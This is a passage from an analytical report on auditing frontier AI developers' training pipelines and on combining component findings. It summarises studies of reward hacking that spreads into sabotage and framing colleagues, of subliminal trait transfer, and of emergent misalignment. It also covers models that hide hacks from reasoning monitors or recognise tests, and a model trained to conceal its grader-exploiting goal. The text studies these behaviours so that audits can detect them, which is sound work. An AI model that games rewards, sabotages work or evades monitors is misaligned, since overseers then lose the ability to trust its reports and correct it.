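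A rule based on test scores is more directly tied to what matters, but scores are noisy. If a model answers half of all questions correctly, its score on 200 random questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 5 points. A rule that required a new audit after a 5-point rise would therefore trigger one by chance in about one in six comparisons of an unchanged model. Asking more questions, or asking both versions the same ones, would reduce the noise but would not reveal changes in abilities the test doesn't measure.

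The auditor could instead call a change material if it could make any subclaim in the safety case false. This test fits the definition of a material finding as one that could change a reasonable reader's decision. It covers changes to thresholds and permissions as well as weights, but it requires judgment about each change, and the developer has an incentive to call its own changes minor.

The auditor can limit the developer's influence over which changes get reviewed by requiring an automatic log of all changes and fully reviewing a random sample of those the developer classified as minor. Even if a sample of 59 contains no material changes, 1 per cent of the changes classified as minor could still be material. At a company that makes 1,000 such changes a month, that rate would leave about ten material changes unreviewed each month.

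## Pipelines whose parts cannot be cleanly separated

To decide which findings still hold after a change, an auditor needs to know how each component can affect the others. The effects of raising a filter's threshold are fairly easy to trace. Changes to training are harder to trace, because a model can acquire behaviors from data, scores and settings that seem unrelated to those behaviors. Developers also use models to produce data, grades and code for the next model, so a fault can spread through components that would each pass their own audit.

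### "Changing anything changes everything"

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls this problem the CACE principle, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In ordinary software, a programmer can rewrite the inside of a module as long as its outputs still meet a written specification. Developers use machine learning when they cannot write such a specification, so the model's behaviour depends on its data. Changing one input can change how the model uses all the others.

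Suppose a bank trains a model to predict a credit score from income and house value. Both inputs have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the true score is their sum. The model gives each input a weight of 1. If the bank removes income, the best weight for house value becomes 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, because house value also stands in for the missing income. An earlier finding about how the model uses the housing data no longer holds, even though that data hasn't changed.

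The principle also applies to training settings, sampling methods and the choice of data. If a model has learned from readings that are always too high, correcting the readings without retraining the model can make its predictions worse. Sculley and colleagues also warn of "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge, so the owner cannot tell what a change will affect.

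The paper draws on experience rather than experiments, and it predates today's language models. Some links between components are much weaker than others, so a partial audit can still be useful, even though the principle taken literally implies otherwise. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, by Neumann and Singh, borrows a comparison of AI supply chains to a blended soup, whose ingredients can't be separated again as a salad's can, but adds that some mechanisms remain separate enough to audit individually. Whether a system can be divided into parts also depends on how closely the auditor looks. A content-moderation service can seem to be one component from outside, but it may contain a model, several filters and a queue for human review.

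### Models that produce their successors' data

Developers use existing models to write, select and rate training material for new ones. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless fault that spread this way. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality. Only 2.5 per cent of responses used that personality, but they contained 66.7 per cent of all mentions of the word. On average, a "Nerdy" response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other response.

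Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI also found many such mentions in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product to suppress the mentions.

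An auditor who asked whether the reward favoured playful answers would probably have passed it. An auditor of the fine-tuning data would have seen acceptable answers that occasionally mentioned goblins. Auditors could have exposed the problem earlier by comparing word frequencies with and without the Nerdy instructions, and the reward's scores for answers with and without goblins. OpenAI later made the second comparison and found that the reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked.

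More serious faults can pass from model to model in the same way. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) fine-tuned open-weight models on another model's answers, some of which passed a test by cheating. The models learned to cheat even when as little as 1 per cent of the answers contained cheating, and later reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour and spread it to other kinds of tasks. A small random sample of the answers would often miss cheating this rare.

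Faults can also build up over generations of models. Suppose new sources give every model a fault in 1 per cent of its answers, and each model also inherits 90 per cent of its predecessor's fault rate. The rates for the first three models are 1, 1.9 and 2.7 per cent, and later rates approach 10 per cent. In general, if new sources add *a* and each model inherits a fraction *b* of the previous rate, the rate approaches *a*/(1 − *b*) when *b* is below 1. If *a* is still 1 per cent but *b* is 0.5, the rate approaches 2 per cent.

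Testing a single model does not reveal *b*. An auditor could estimate it by taking two teachers with different fault rates, fine-tuning a copy of the same small model on each teacher's answers, and dividing the difference between the students' fault rates by the difference between the teachers' fault rates.

### Models that grade and monitor

OpenAI's guidelines call for hiding a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), from graders so that it stays useful for monitoring. Developers have repeatedly exposed it to graders by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected less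 than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6 samples, mostly near the end of training.

OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses similar mistakes in the training of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well monitors could use the models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outside reviewer mostly agreed, judging in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern about deploying the affected models.

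One auditor could find that the monitors correctly flagged whatever appeared in the reasoning, and another could find that the graders gave good answers high scores. Neither finding would show that the graders had also received the reasoning.

Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random samples of the exact text that the reward function receives. If 8 per cent of samples contained the reasoning, and the reader recognised it, the chance of finding at least one would be 99.98 per cent (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰). But at a rate of 0.01 per cent, the chance would be 1 per cent. A program could search for such rare errors by changing only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and checking whether the score changes.

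Redwood estimates that staff could have noticed the larger error in a few hours and built a fairly reliable check in a couple of person-weeks. It acknowledges that it is speculating about events inside Anthropic, but guesses that many groups built training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for making sure they all hid the reasoning from the graders.

Vadlamani and colleagues point out that if another model audits the graders or monitors, somebody then has to audit that model. If the auditing model is a copy of the one it examines, the two may also miss the same faults.

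### Shared code and machines

Components that never exchange data can still depend on the same software. The hypothetical developer's eight components might all use one program to load models and another to store logs. An auditor who gave each component to a different team could receive eight favourable findings that all relied on the same faulty log.

Old code and settings also commonly cause trouble. Sculley and colleagues observe that a mature system can have far more lines of configuration than ordinary code, and that engineers may treat checking the configuration as unimportant. They cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. An auditor who examined only the current trading strategy would have had no reason to look at that code.

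Shared machines also let one part of the pipeline affect another in ways that a diagram of data flows would not show. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers a model that uses its access to tamper with the company's systems, for example by altering the results of safety research. An auditor of the hypothetical developer's capability tests should therefore ask which accounts can change the stored results, and whether any internal agent has such an account.

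### Tests that feed back into training

A developer that finds a fault will usually retrain the model and test it again. This is sensible, but if the developer keeps using the same test, the test gradually becomes part of the training process.

Selection alone can distort the result. Suppose ten checkpoints each give an unsafe answer to 5 per cent of requests. The developer tests each on 500 requests and releases the one with the fewest unsafe answers. On average, the chosen checkpoint's measured rate will be about 3.5 per cent by luck, although it is no safer than the others. An auditor who reviewed only the final test would find that staff ran it correctly.

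Training directly on the failures can distort the evidence further. Redwood Research warns that training a model on trap scenarios may teach it to recognise tests. A developer that selects against the cheating it has observed may be left with cheating that its tests miss. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

The auditor can keep a set of tests that the developer has never seen and use it only after the developer has chosen a model. But once the developer learns which questions the model failed and retrains it, the auditor needs new questions. The auditor should therefore also ask how many times the developer has used each of its own tests to choose or change a model.

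### Agents that write the pipeline

AI agents now write much of the code that connects these components. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic also reports that in August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work, and that AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent.

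The companies reported these figures themselves, and the figures measure different things. A share of code does not show how important the code is. In Anthropic's figures, an AI "leads" if it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. That person does not have to understand the work. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

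In the eight-component example, the agents' code could end up in the data filters, the graders, the tests and the monitors. An auditor who checked only the agents' permissions and action logs could miss a subtle error in code the agents were allowed to change. Bodkin and colleagues note that if that error affects a trained model, the developer may never detect it, and fixing it requires retraining.

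Chan and colleagues propose one possible check, "oversight red-teaming", which Bodkin and colleagues describe. The developer directs an AI system to sabotage the research process, for instance by spoiling an experiment, and sees whether the developer's normal oversight detects it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this mainly tests the automated oversight, not whether staff understand the work. It also covers only the kinds of sabotage that somebody thought to try.

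### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass on a trait through data that appear unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. The basic design has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
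2. They discard any answer that is badly formatted or contains anything except the numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

After fine-tuning, the student sometimes names the teacher's favourite animal much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. In Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, they found it for only four animals.

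An auditor of the training data would pass these lists. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 examples per dataset, and someone could read all of them without finding any mention of an animal.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them, whose size is set by its "rank". For a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000.

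With a teacher that had a preference for wolves, the share of the Qwen student's answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9 per cent to 50.4 per cent at rank 32. The share was only 10.3 per cent at rank 512, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. The rank-32 student also mentioned wolves in only 12.9 per cent of answers when the researchers removed the standard system prompt that had accompanied the training examples.

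These limits make subliminal learning a less likely threat to a developer that fine-tunes all of a model's weights. But they mean that an auditor who tests a model under a different system prompt could miss a trait that appears under the usual one. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the explanation also covers the GPT results.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that researchers observe subliminal learning most consistently when teacher and student come from the same original model. It can also occur between different models if the teacher's examples cover a broad range of subjects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also acquire traits related to the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's exact preference may miss what changed.

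In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed the teacher's text entirely. Their student models wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge model that preferred one animal scored the lists. The researchers compared each run with another whose judge preferred a different animal. They excluded two of the 48 combinations of model, judge, list type and animals. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved towards the judge's animal, at a false-discovery rate of 5 per cent.

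The students had fewer than two billion parameters, and the effects were small. In several positive results, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names typically changed by about 7 per cent, and in some of those cases the student's actual choices did not measurably change. However, Kim and Choi also report that judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers affected the students' outputs. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

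To catch such transfer, an auditor would have to examine both the data and the model that wrote or scored it. The auditor could ask the developer to train a second student with a different teacher or judge, then compare the two students under the prompts used in training and several others. That takes an additional training run, so the comparison would probably use small models.

### Emergent misalignment

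Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning models on a narrow set of bad behaviours, such as writing code full of bugs, made them misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect they called emergent misalignment. UK AISI summarised the finding as "broad misalignment across other domains".

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports results from fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

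A data auditor checking for excluded subjects, such as biological weapons, would approve a dataset of bad financial advice. Testing the model's financial answers would reveal a problem with those answers, but not that the model's behavior had also changed on other subjects. To detect those changes, the developer would have to ask the model the same broad set of questions before and after every fine-tuning run, however narrow its subject.

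Auditors also need to test a model broadly after a repair. The researchers tried to correct the Llama model by adjusting its internal activity in the direction associated with honesty. Two versions of the method raised its honesty score to 79.4 and 74.6 per cent, well above the original model's, but 24.2 and 20.8 per cent of its answers were still misaligned. An auditor who tested only honesty would have concluded that the repaired model was better than the original.

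The choice of questions matters because the damage varies between them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity while reading a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This might help auditors choose questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide the misalignment, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers. The auditor should therefore include some prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, even when testing unrelated subjects.

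### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training environments

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a model may end a program before the tests run, so nothing fails. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to reward hack can lead to wider misbehaviour.

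Researchers gave a pre-trained model information about possible hacks, either in its instructions or through further training on invented documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments. Models that learned to hack the tasks also behaved badly in unrelated evaluations, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users.

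Outsiders could not repeat the study exactly, because Anthropic has not released Claude's weights or the details of its training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reproduced the design at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. When the instructions described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack in most settings. Only the two Olmo models did so when they were taught the hacks through about 70,000 invented documents instead. The table gives the misalignment rates for the Olmo runs that used these documents.

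| Model and run | Overall misalignment score | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

An auditor who saw only the first run's overall score of 12.8 per cent would not know that the model framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials of one test.

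Golechha and colleagues conclude that the hacking was consistent but the wider misalignment was not. It is also unclear which stage caused the misalignment. In two of the four models, the documents increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. The smaller Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned in a comparison run without hacks.

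In some of the team's own runs, a configuration mistake crossed stages by combining the documents with the instructions about hacking. Some of the most extreme misbehaviour came from those runs. The team reported the mistake and published the results separately.

They also noticed that a training setting could affect the evidence available to monitors. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. With a higher penalty, one model more often hacked a task without mentioning it in its written reasoning. A team might choose that penalty to keep training stable, without knowing that it could make monitoring less reliable.

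An auditor of the coding tests would have seen scores rise and might have approved the training run. Checking that the grader counted passed tests correctly would not have revealed the hacking, because the hacks made the tests pass. Reading a sample of highly scored attempts probably would have. The auditor would also have needed broad behavioural tests and a comparison model trained with the loopholes closed to discover the hacking's wider effects.

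*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compared two versions of a coding environment, one containing 103 problems with deliberately incorrect tests and one with the loopholes closed. The researchers also trained models on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not protect them from emergent misalignment.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with three remedies: preventing the hacking, making safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable there ("inoculation prompting"). Inoculation prompting poses a problem for an audit divided into parts because it can reduce the wider misbehaviour while leaving the hacking in place. An auditor of the environments might fail them even though an auditor of the finished model saw an improvement.

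### Drawing the boundary around the whole loop

An auditor can handle these links by auditing all the components in a loop together. For subliminal learning, one team would examine the teacher, its data and the student, and could compare the student's behaviour with the teacher's. Separate audits of the data and the model might never make that comparison.

Treating the loop as one component makes the audit larger and requires several kinds of expertise at once. If the auditor finds a fault in the loop, there may be no single owner to fix it. The loop can also grow to include almost everything. The hypothetical developer's agents write code for the other components, and most of those components help shape the next model that the agents will use. An auditor who put the whole loop in one component would again be auditing the company as a whole.

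Treating each model version separately makes the task manageable. If model 5 generates data for model 6, and model 6 generates data for model 7, the auditor can examine the loop as a chain, one step at a time. This requires provenance records that identify the version behind each dataset, grade and code change. Two models that change each other during the same run still have to stay in one component, as when a developer updates a grader with the answers it is currently grading.

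### Auditing the dependency graph

An auditor can examine the links between components instead of enlarging the components. Eight components have 8 × 7 = 56 possible one-way links. For each important dataset or model, the auditor asks what went into it and what uses its output.

Sculley and colleagues describe a tool that lets engineers label data sources and automatically checks that every dependency has a label. With a graph of these dependencies, OpenAI could have looked up which fine-tuning data contained answers from the goblin-friendly training, and which later models had used that data. But the developer has to keep the graph current, and every new experiment adds links to it.

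Some links are outside the developer's control. People may publish a model's answers on the web, and the developer may later collect them as training data without knowing their origin. Golechha and colleagues note that documents about reward hacking could easily enter pre-training data, and may already have done so.

A graph also shows only that one component could affect another, not how much. The auditor can measure important links by changing one input and keeping the rest the same, as in the test that edits a model's reasoning and checks whether the score changes. That test takes little compute because it doesn't require training a new model. Replacing the teacher model that generated a dataset takes much more, so the auditor would have to reserve such experiments for the links that matter most to the safety case.

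### Requiring cleaner interfaces

Developers could remove some of the links instead of asking auditors to trace them. They could send graders only the final answer, keep internal agents from changing stored test results, and use the same version of each grader throughout a training run. They could also choose a judge from a different model family, which prevented detectable transfer in Kim and Choi's experiments.

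Each restriction has drawbacks. Sculley and colleagues recommend fixed, versioned copies of inputs that might change, but warn that copies become outdated and that maintaining several versions takes work. An old grader may fail to recognise a stronger model's mistakes. A judge from another model family may be less capable, and using another company's model could expose confidential training data.

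The auditor also has to test each restriction, because a technical error like Anthropic's can break a written rule. For example, the auditor could try to read the protected reasoning through the grader's ordinary connection.

### Testing the end product

A developer might argue that none of this matters if the finished model behaves well. Testing the finished model can catch faults from any stage, including stages nobody thought to audit, and doesn't require agreement on where one component ends and the next begins.

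But a test can miss behaviour that depends on context, as the wolf experiment shows, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently in use. Even a successful test shows only that something is wrong. OpenAI's staff noticed the goblins in GPT-5.5 immediately, but by then the model had learned from the affected data.

Auditors can at least measure how often their methods miss a known fault. In an Anthropic exercise, four teams investigated a finished model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its graders while hiding that aim. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) provides a similar model that others can use to test auditing methods. Success on such a model would show that a method can find one planted objective, but it would be weaker evidence that the method can find an objective that arose by accident in ordinary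 training.

End-product tests are still the best protection against unknown links, but they do not replace evidence about the pipeline. For instance, if an auditor knows that a grader rewarded cheating, testers can look for cheating in other tasks instead of relying on a general set of questions to reveal it.

### Whether redesign would slow research

The case against redesigning pipelines for auditors is that much of the pipelines' speed comes from the links auditors want to remove. Researchers reuse a model's answers as data, turn a good model into a grader, and give agents broad access so the agents can run experiments without waiting. Vadlamani and colleagues describe strong competitive pressure to release models quickly. A developer could fall behind if it separated these functions and its competitors did not.

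A developer may also replace a redesigned pipeline before it has saved as much work as the redesign took. If rebuilding a data pipeline takes 60 person-weeks and then saves 3 person-weeks every week, recovering the effort takes 20 weeks. A developer that releases a major model about every 16 weeks might replace the pipeline before then. Regulators could make this worse by requiring a standard interface too early. Sculley and colleagues found no widely accepted way to describe a stream of data or a model to the components that use it, so a fixed standard could preserve a poor design.

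They also give the best argument for replacing a tangled pipeline. Tangled pipelines make errors hard to find and require expensive tests of the whole system. Replacing one is a major investment, but they say it can dramatically reduce later costs and speed up further work. They base this on engineering experience and do not estimate how long a frontier developer would take to recover the cost. The 20-week calculation also leaves out any harm to outsiders that a cleaner pipeline would prevent.

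Redwood estimates that a check on exposed reasoning would take a couple of person-weeks, which is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Keeping grader versions fixed and restricting who can edit test results should also be feasible without rebuilding the whole pipeline. Banning training on model-written data would be far more disruptive, and the experiments on subliminal learning are too small and too dependent on particular settings to justify a ban.

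## Combining findings on parts into a conclusion about the whole

After examining the components and the links between them, an auditor still has to combine the findings into one conclusion. Even if every finding is correct, the auditor can make an abstraction error. Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds. One is configuration drift, which makes a sound finding out of date. The other three can mislead readers as soon as the report comes out.

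### Abstraction errors

Portfolio blindness means judging a developer by its most visible or best-behaved system. A developer may safeguard its chat product well but sell a government agency a variant with different guardrails, or copy custom weights to a data centre that a customer controls. A favourable finding about the chat product is still true, but it is misleading as a description of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily end up focusing on whatever is simplest to inspect, often without meaning to.

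Safety can also be non-compositional, meaning that safe components can make an unsafe system. A model may refuse to write an attack when asked outright, yet carry out the same attack inside an agent that splits the work into a dozen steps that each look innocent. Neumann and Singh imagine a company chatbot for employees' mental health. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the result as a mental health crisis. A language model then writes a suitable reply to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report on someone who had a stressful day. An auditor who tested whether the database retrieved the right messages and whether the model wrote a suitable reply would pass both.

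This error can also make a system look worse than it is. A model with dangerous abilities or a tendency to deceive may pose little risk under strong controls, so an auditor who tested only the model without those controls would overstate the danger.

Boundary mismatch is a security problem. The public API may have good authentication, usage limits and abuse monitoring, while the weights, code repositories and experiment records are on servers with much weaker protection. A thief would target those servers, but an auditor who tests only the API would learn nothing about them, even by doubling the number of attacks.

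### Company-wide and narrow audits

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditing the company as a whole is the best way to reach confident conclusions, though it is hard to do. Models, hardware and governance interact, and a model can cause harm without ever leaving the company. They accept that a single audit may focus on one component, as long as the auditor relates the conclusion to the whole company and other audits cover the rest. There is no standard method for combining the results. They call for research on an "organizational safety and security case" that would combine them, and describe their assurance levels as an early step.

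Narrow audits are more precise. In a sample conclusion for AAL-1, the auditors had three weeks of API access and "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A reader can see what the auditors looked for, how long they had and what access they used, and another team could repeat the work. A claim that a company manages its risks well is much harder to check. Narrow audits are also cheaper, and auditors can finish them before the system changes. An auditor who looks only at the whole may be unable to say which part needs fixing. Neumann and Singh point out that someone who examines a finished application from outside can observe the outcomes but not how they come about.

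This defence of narrow audits depends on auditors stating their limits well, which published reports have often failed to do. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly they covered each of nine subjects. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators examined and 1.30 for limitations, but 0.56 for assumptions, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Most of the reports came from developers, not outside evaluators, and reporting may have improved since. The scores also measure how much the reports disclosed, not how good the evaluations were.

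Narrow audits are better at refuting safety claims than confirming them. If a claim depends on a component that fails, the auditor can reject the claim without looking further, but if the component passes, the claim may still be false for other reasons. A narrow audit is therefore enough for a customer choosing one product or a regulator looking for a violation. Anyone who wants to know whether a developer could cause a catastrophe by any route needs a company-wide conclusion, even though it will be less precise.

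### How eight probable claims combine

Suppose the hypothetical developer's main claim requires eight subclaims to be true, one for each component, and the auditor considers each 95 per cent likely to be true. If the failures are independent, then despite the auditor's confidence in each subclaim, the chance that all eight are true is only 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent.

If the failures are not independent, the chance that all eight subclaims hold can be anywhere from 60 to 95 per cent. It is 60 per cent if no two subclaims ever fail together, because the eight 5 per cent risks then add up to 40 per cent, and 95 per cent if they always fail together, because the total risk is then only 5 per cent.

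Subclaims can fail together when their failures share a cause. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance that an attacker controls an administrator account that can alter every component, which would make all eight subclaims false. Each subclaim still has a 5 per cent chance of being false overall, and failures from other causes are independent. Without the attacker, each subclaim has a (0.05 − 0.03)/0.97, or about 2.1 per cent, chance of being false. The chance that all eight hold is 0.97 × 0.979⁸, or about 82 per cent.

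That is better than 66 per cent, but a common cause of failure makes the result worse for safeguards that are meant to back each other up. The developer relies on its filters to catch requests that the model fails to refuse. If the two safeguards fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent. With the attacker, it is about 3 per cent, twelve times as high.

| How the failures are related | All eight subclaims hold | Two backup safeguards both fail |
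|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 60% | 0% |
| They are independent | 66% | 0.25% |
| One attacker could cause them all | 82% | 3% |
| They always coincide | 95% | 5% |

The auditors' own work can also have common causes of error. Two teams may have relied on the same logs, used the same test questions or interviewed the same manager. The lead auditor can find such overlaps by listing the people, machines, records and tests behind each finding and looking for entries that recur.

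Working backwards, an auditor who wants to be 95 per cent sure that all eight subclaims hold, however their failures are related, needs the eight risks of failure to add up to no more than 5 per cent. Each subclaim would then have to be about 99.4 per cent likely to hold. Few auditors could justify such a figure for a grader or a release procedure, and the 95 per cent was itself a judgment. The lead auditor can report the range instead of a single number, and can recommend an independent backup for the weakest subclaims so that the main claim no longer depends on every one of them.

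### Group audits

Financial auditors face a similar problem when a company has many subsidiaries. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022) sets out how to handle it. A "group auditor" divides the business into components, which may be subsidiaries, branches, functions or activities. "Component auditors", who often know the local business and law better, examine some of the components and report back to the group auditor.

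The standard defines aggregation risk as the probability that uncorrected and undetected errors add up to a material amount. Suppose $5 million is material for the group, and each of eight subsidiaries has an undetected error of $1 million. No single error is material, but the total is $8 million. The group auditor must therefore set a lower working limit for each component than for the group. Component auditors must also report errors that look small to them, unless they are clearly trivial for the group, because only the group auditor sees the total.

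The partner who leads the group audit remains responsible for all of it. The partner must establish that the component auditors are competent and have enough time, and must be involved enough in their work to judge their conclusions. If a component auditor's work is inadequate, the group auditor decides what more to do and who should do it. According to ICAEW's *Group auditing nine key changes for auditors*, the British version drops the distinction between "significant" and "non-significant" components and applies a risk-based approach to all of them.

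AI auditors most need to copy the part of the standard on consolidation, the step in which the company combines its subsidiaries' figures. The group auditor checks whether the accounts include every entity they should, whether the adjustments are correct and complete, and whether management's judgments show signs of bias. The auditor also confirms that the figures a component auditor examined are the ones in the group accounts. A lead auditor auditing a frontier developer could check whether the list of models is complete, whether staff toned down test results when summarising them for the release committee, and whether every team examined the same checkpoint.

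Safety findings, however, can't be summed like amounts of money. Suppose the safeguards team finds that the filter misses requests written as poems, and the safety-training team finds that the model sometimes answers them. Each team might call its finding minor because the other safeguard exists, even though a request written as a poem could get past both. The lead auditor has to see the minor findings side by side, because stricter limits for each team would not solve this.

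The standard also forbids the group auditor from mentioning component auditors in the report unless the law requires it, in which case the report must state that the mention does not reduce the lead partner's responsibility. This rule would be less suitable for AI audits, where a reader may want to know whether a biologist judged the biology tests. Staufer and colleagues recommend that reports describe the auditors' expertise and background, without names if necessary. A frontier AI audit report could do that and include the same statement about responsibility.

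### Subcontractors in SOC 2 reports

Frontier developers also depend on other companies, such as those that host their servers or run their tests. Accountants have an established way to handle such dependence in SOC 2 reports, which cover the controls a service company uses to protect its customers' data and systems. When the service company relies on a subcontractor, its management may choose between an "inclusive" and a "carve-out" method, according to the American accountants' institute, AICPA (2022).

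Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests both the company and its subcontractor and gives an opinion that covers both, as Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains. Under the carve-out method, the auditor does not examine the subcontractor. The company must still describe what the subcontractor does and what kinds of controls it expects the subcontractor to have, according to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*. The audit firm Schellman says companies use carve-outs when a subcontractor's full cooperation is difficult to get.

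In assume-guarantee terms, a carve-out records what the company assumes about its subcontractor but leaves someone else to check it. Suppose a developer stores its weights in a rented data centre and carves out the landlord. The auditor could truthfully conclude that the weights are secure as long as the landlord controls who enters the building. A reader who wants to know whether the weights are secure still has to find an audit of the landlord and confirm that it covers the same building and period.

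Both methods also require a list of the controls that customers must supply. A frontier developer could provide such a list for business customers who connect its model to their own tools, because the developer's safeguards may not cover what those tools can do.

The AICPA takes a stricter approach in a separate examination of how a company manages its cybersecurity risks. Management is responsible for all the controls in its programme, including those that outside firms operate, and must describe them all. This approach better suits a company-wide conclusion about safety. In a frontier audit, the lead auditor should also choose the method, because the developer's management could otherwise carve out the subcontractor that is hardest to examine. Carve-outs would be acceptable for a caterer or a payroll firm, but not for a company whose failure could by itself expose the weights.

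### Splitting an audit to protect secrets

Brundage and colleagues use the term audit compartmentalisation for letting different teams see different parts of a developer's work. This protects the developer's secrets, but fewer people can then compare one part with another. If four teams each take two of the eight components, only four of the 28 possible pairs are seen by a single team. The data team might know that a set of virology papers got past the filters, and the testers might know that none of their questions covered virology, but neither team would know that the two facts together make a serious finding.

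The simplest remedy is for the lead auditor to see everything, perhaps only on the developer's premises. But that would make the lead auditor a valuable target for spies, and export controls or security rules may prevent any one person from having full access. The teams could instead exchange only the assumptions and guarantees for each component, which are less sensitive than weights or code, though a team is unlikely to write down an assumption it doesn't know it is making. The teams could also compare hashes to confirm that they examined the same checkpoint.

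Security testing is often separate from the rest of an audit because developers already hire specialists for it. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to have those specialists' findings even when the developer hires them separately. Otherwise, nobody may check for problems that lie between ordinary theft and attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning.

Under the group audit standard in financial auditing, a company's management must agree to give the auditor all the relevant information it knows of and unrestricted access to its people. If management's restrictions would leave the auditor unable to give an opinion, the auditor must turn down the work or withdraw. If the law does not allow that, the auditor does what work is possible and states that it cannot give an opinion. Similarly, a lead auditor who cannot compare the findings of separate AI teams could publish the findings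 on each component without an overall conclusion.

At the highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues want several independently chosen teams, each with full access to the organisation and no dependencies shared with the others. This is nearly the opposite of dividing the audit into compartments. The teams could catch one another's mistakes, but each would also know all the organisation's secrets.

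### The Boeing 737 MAX

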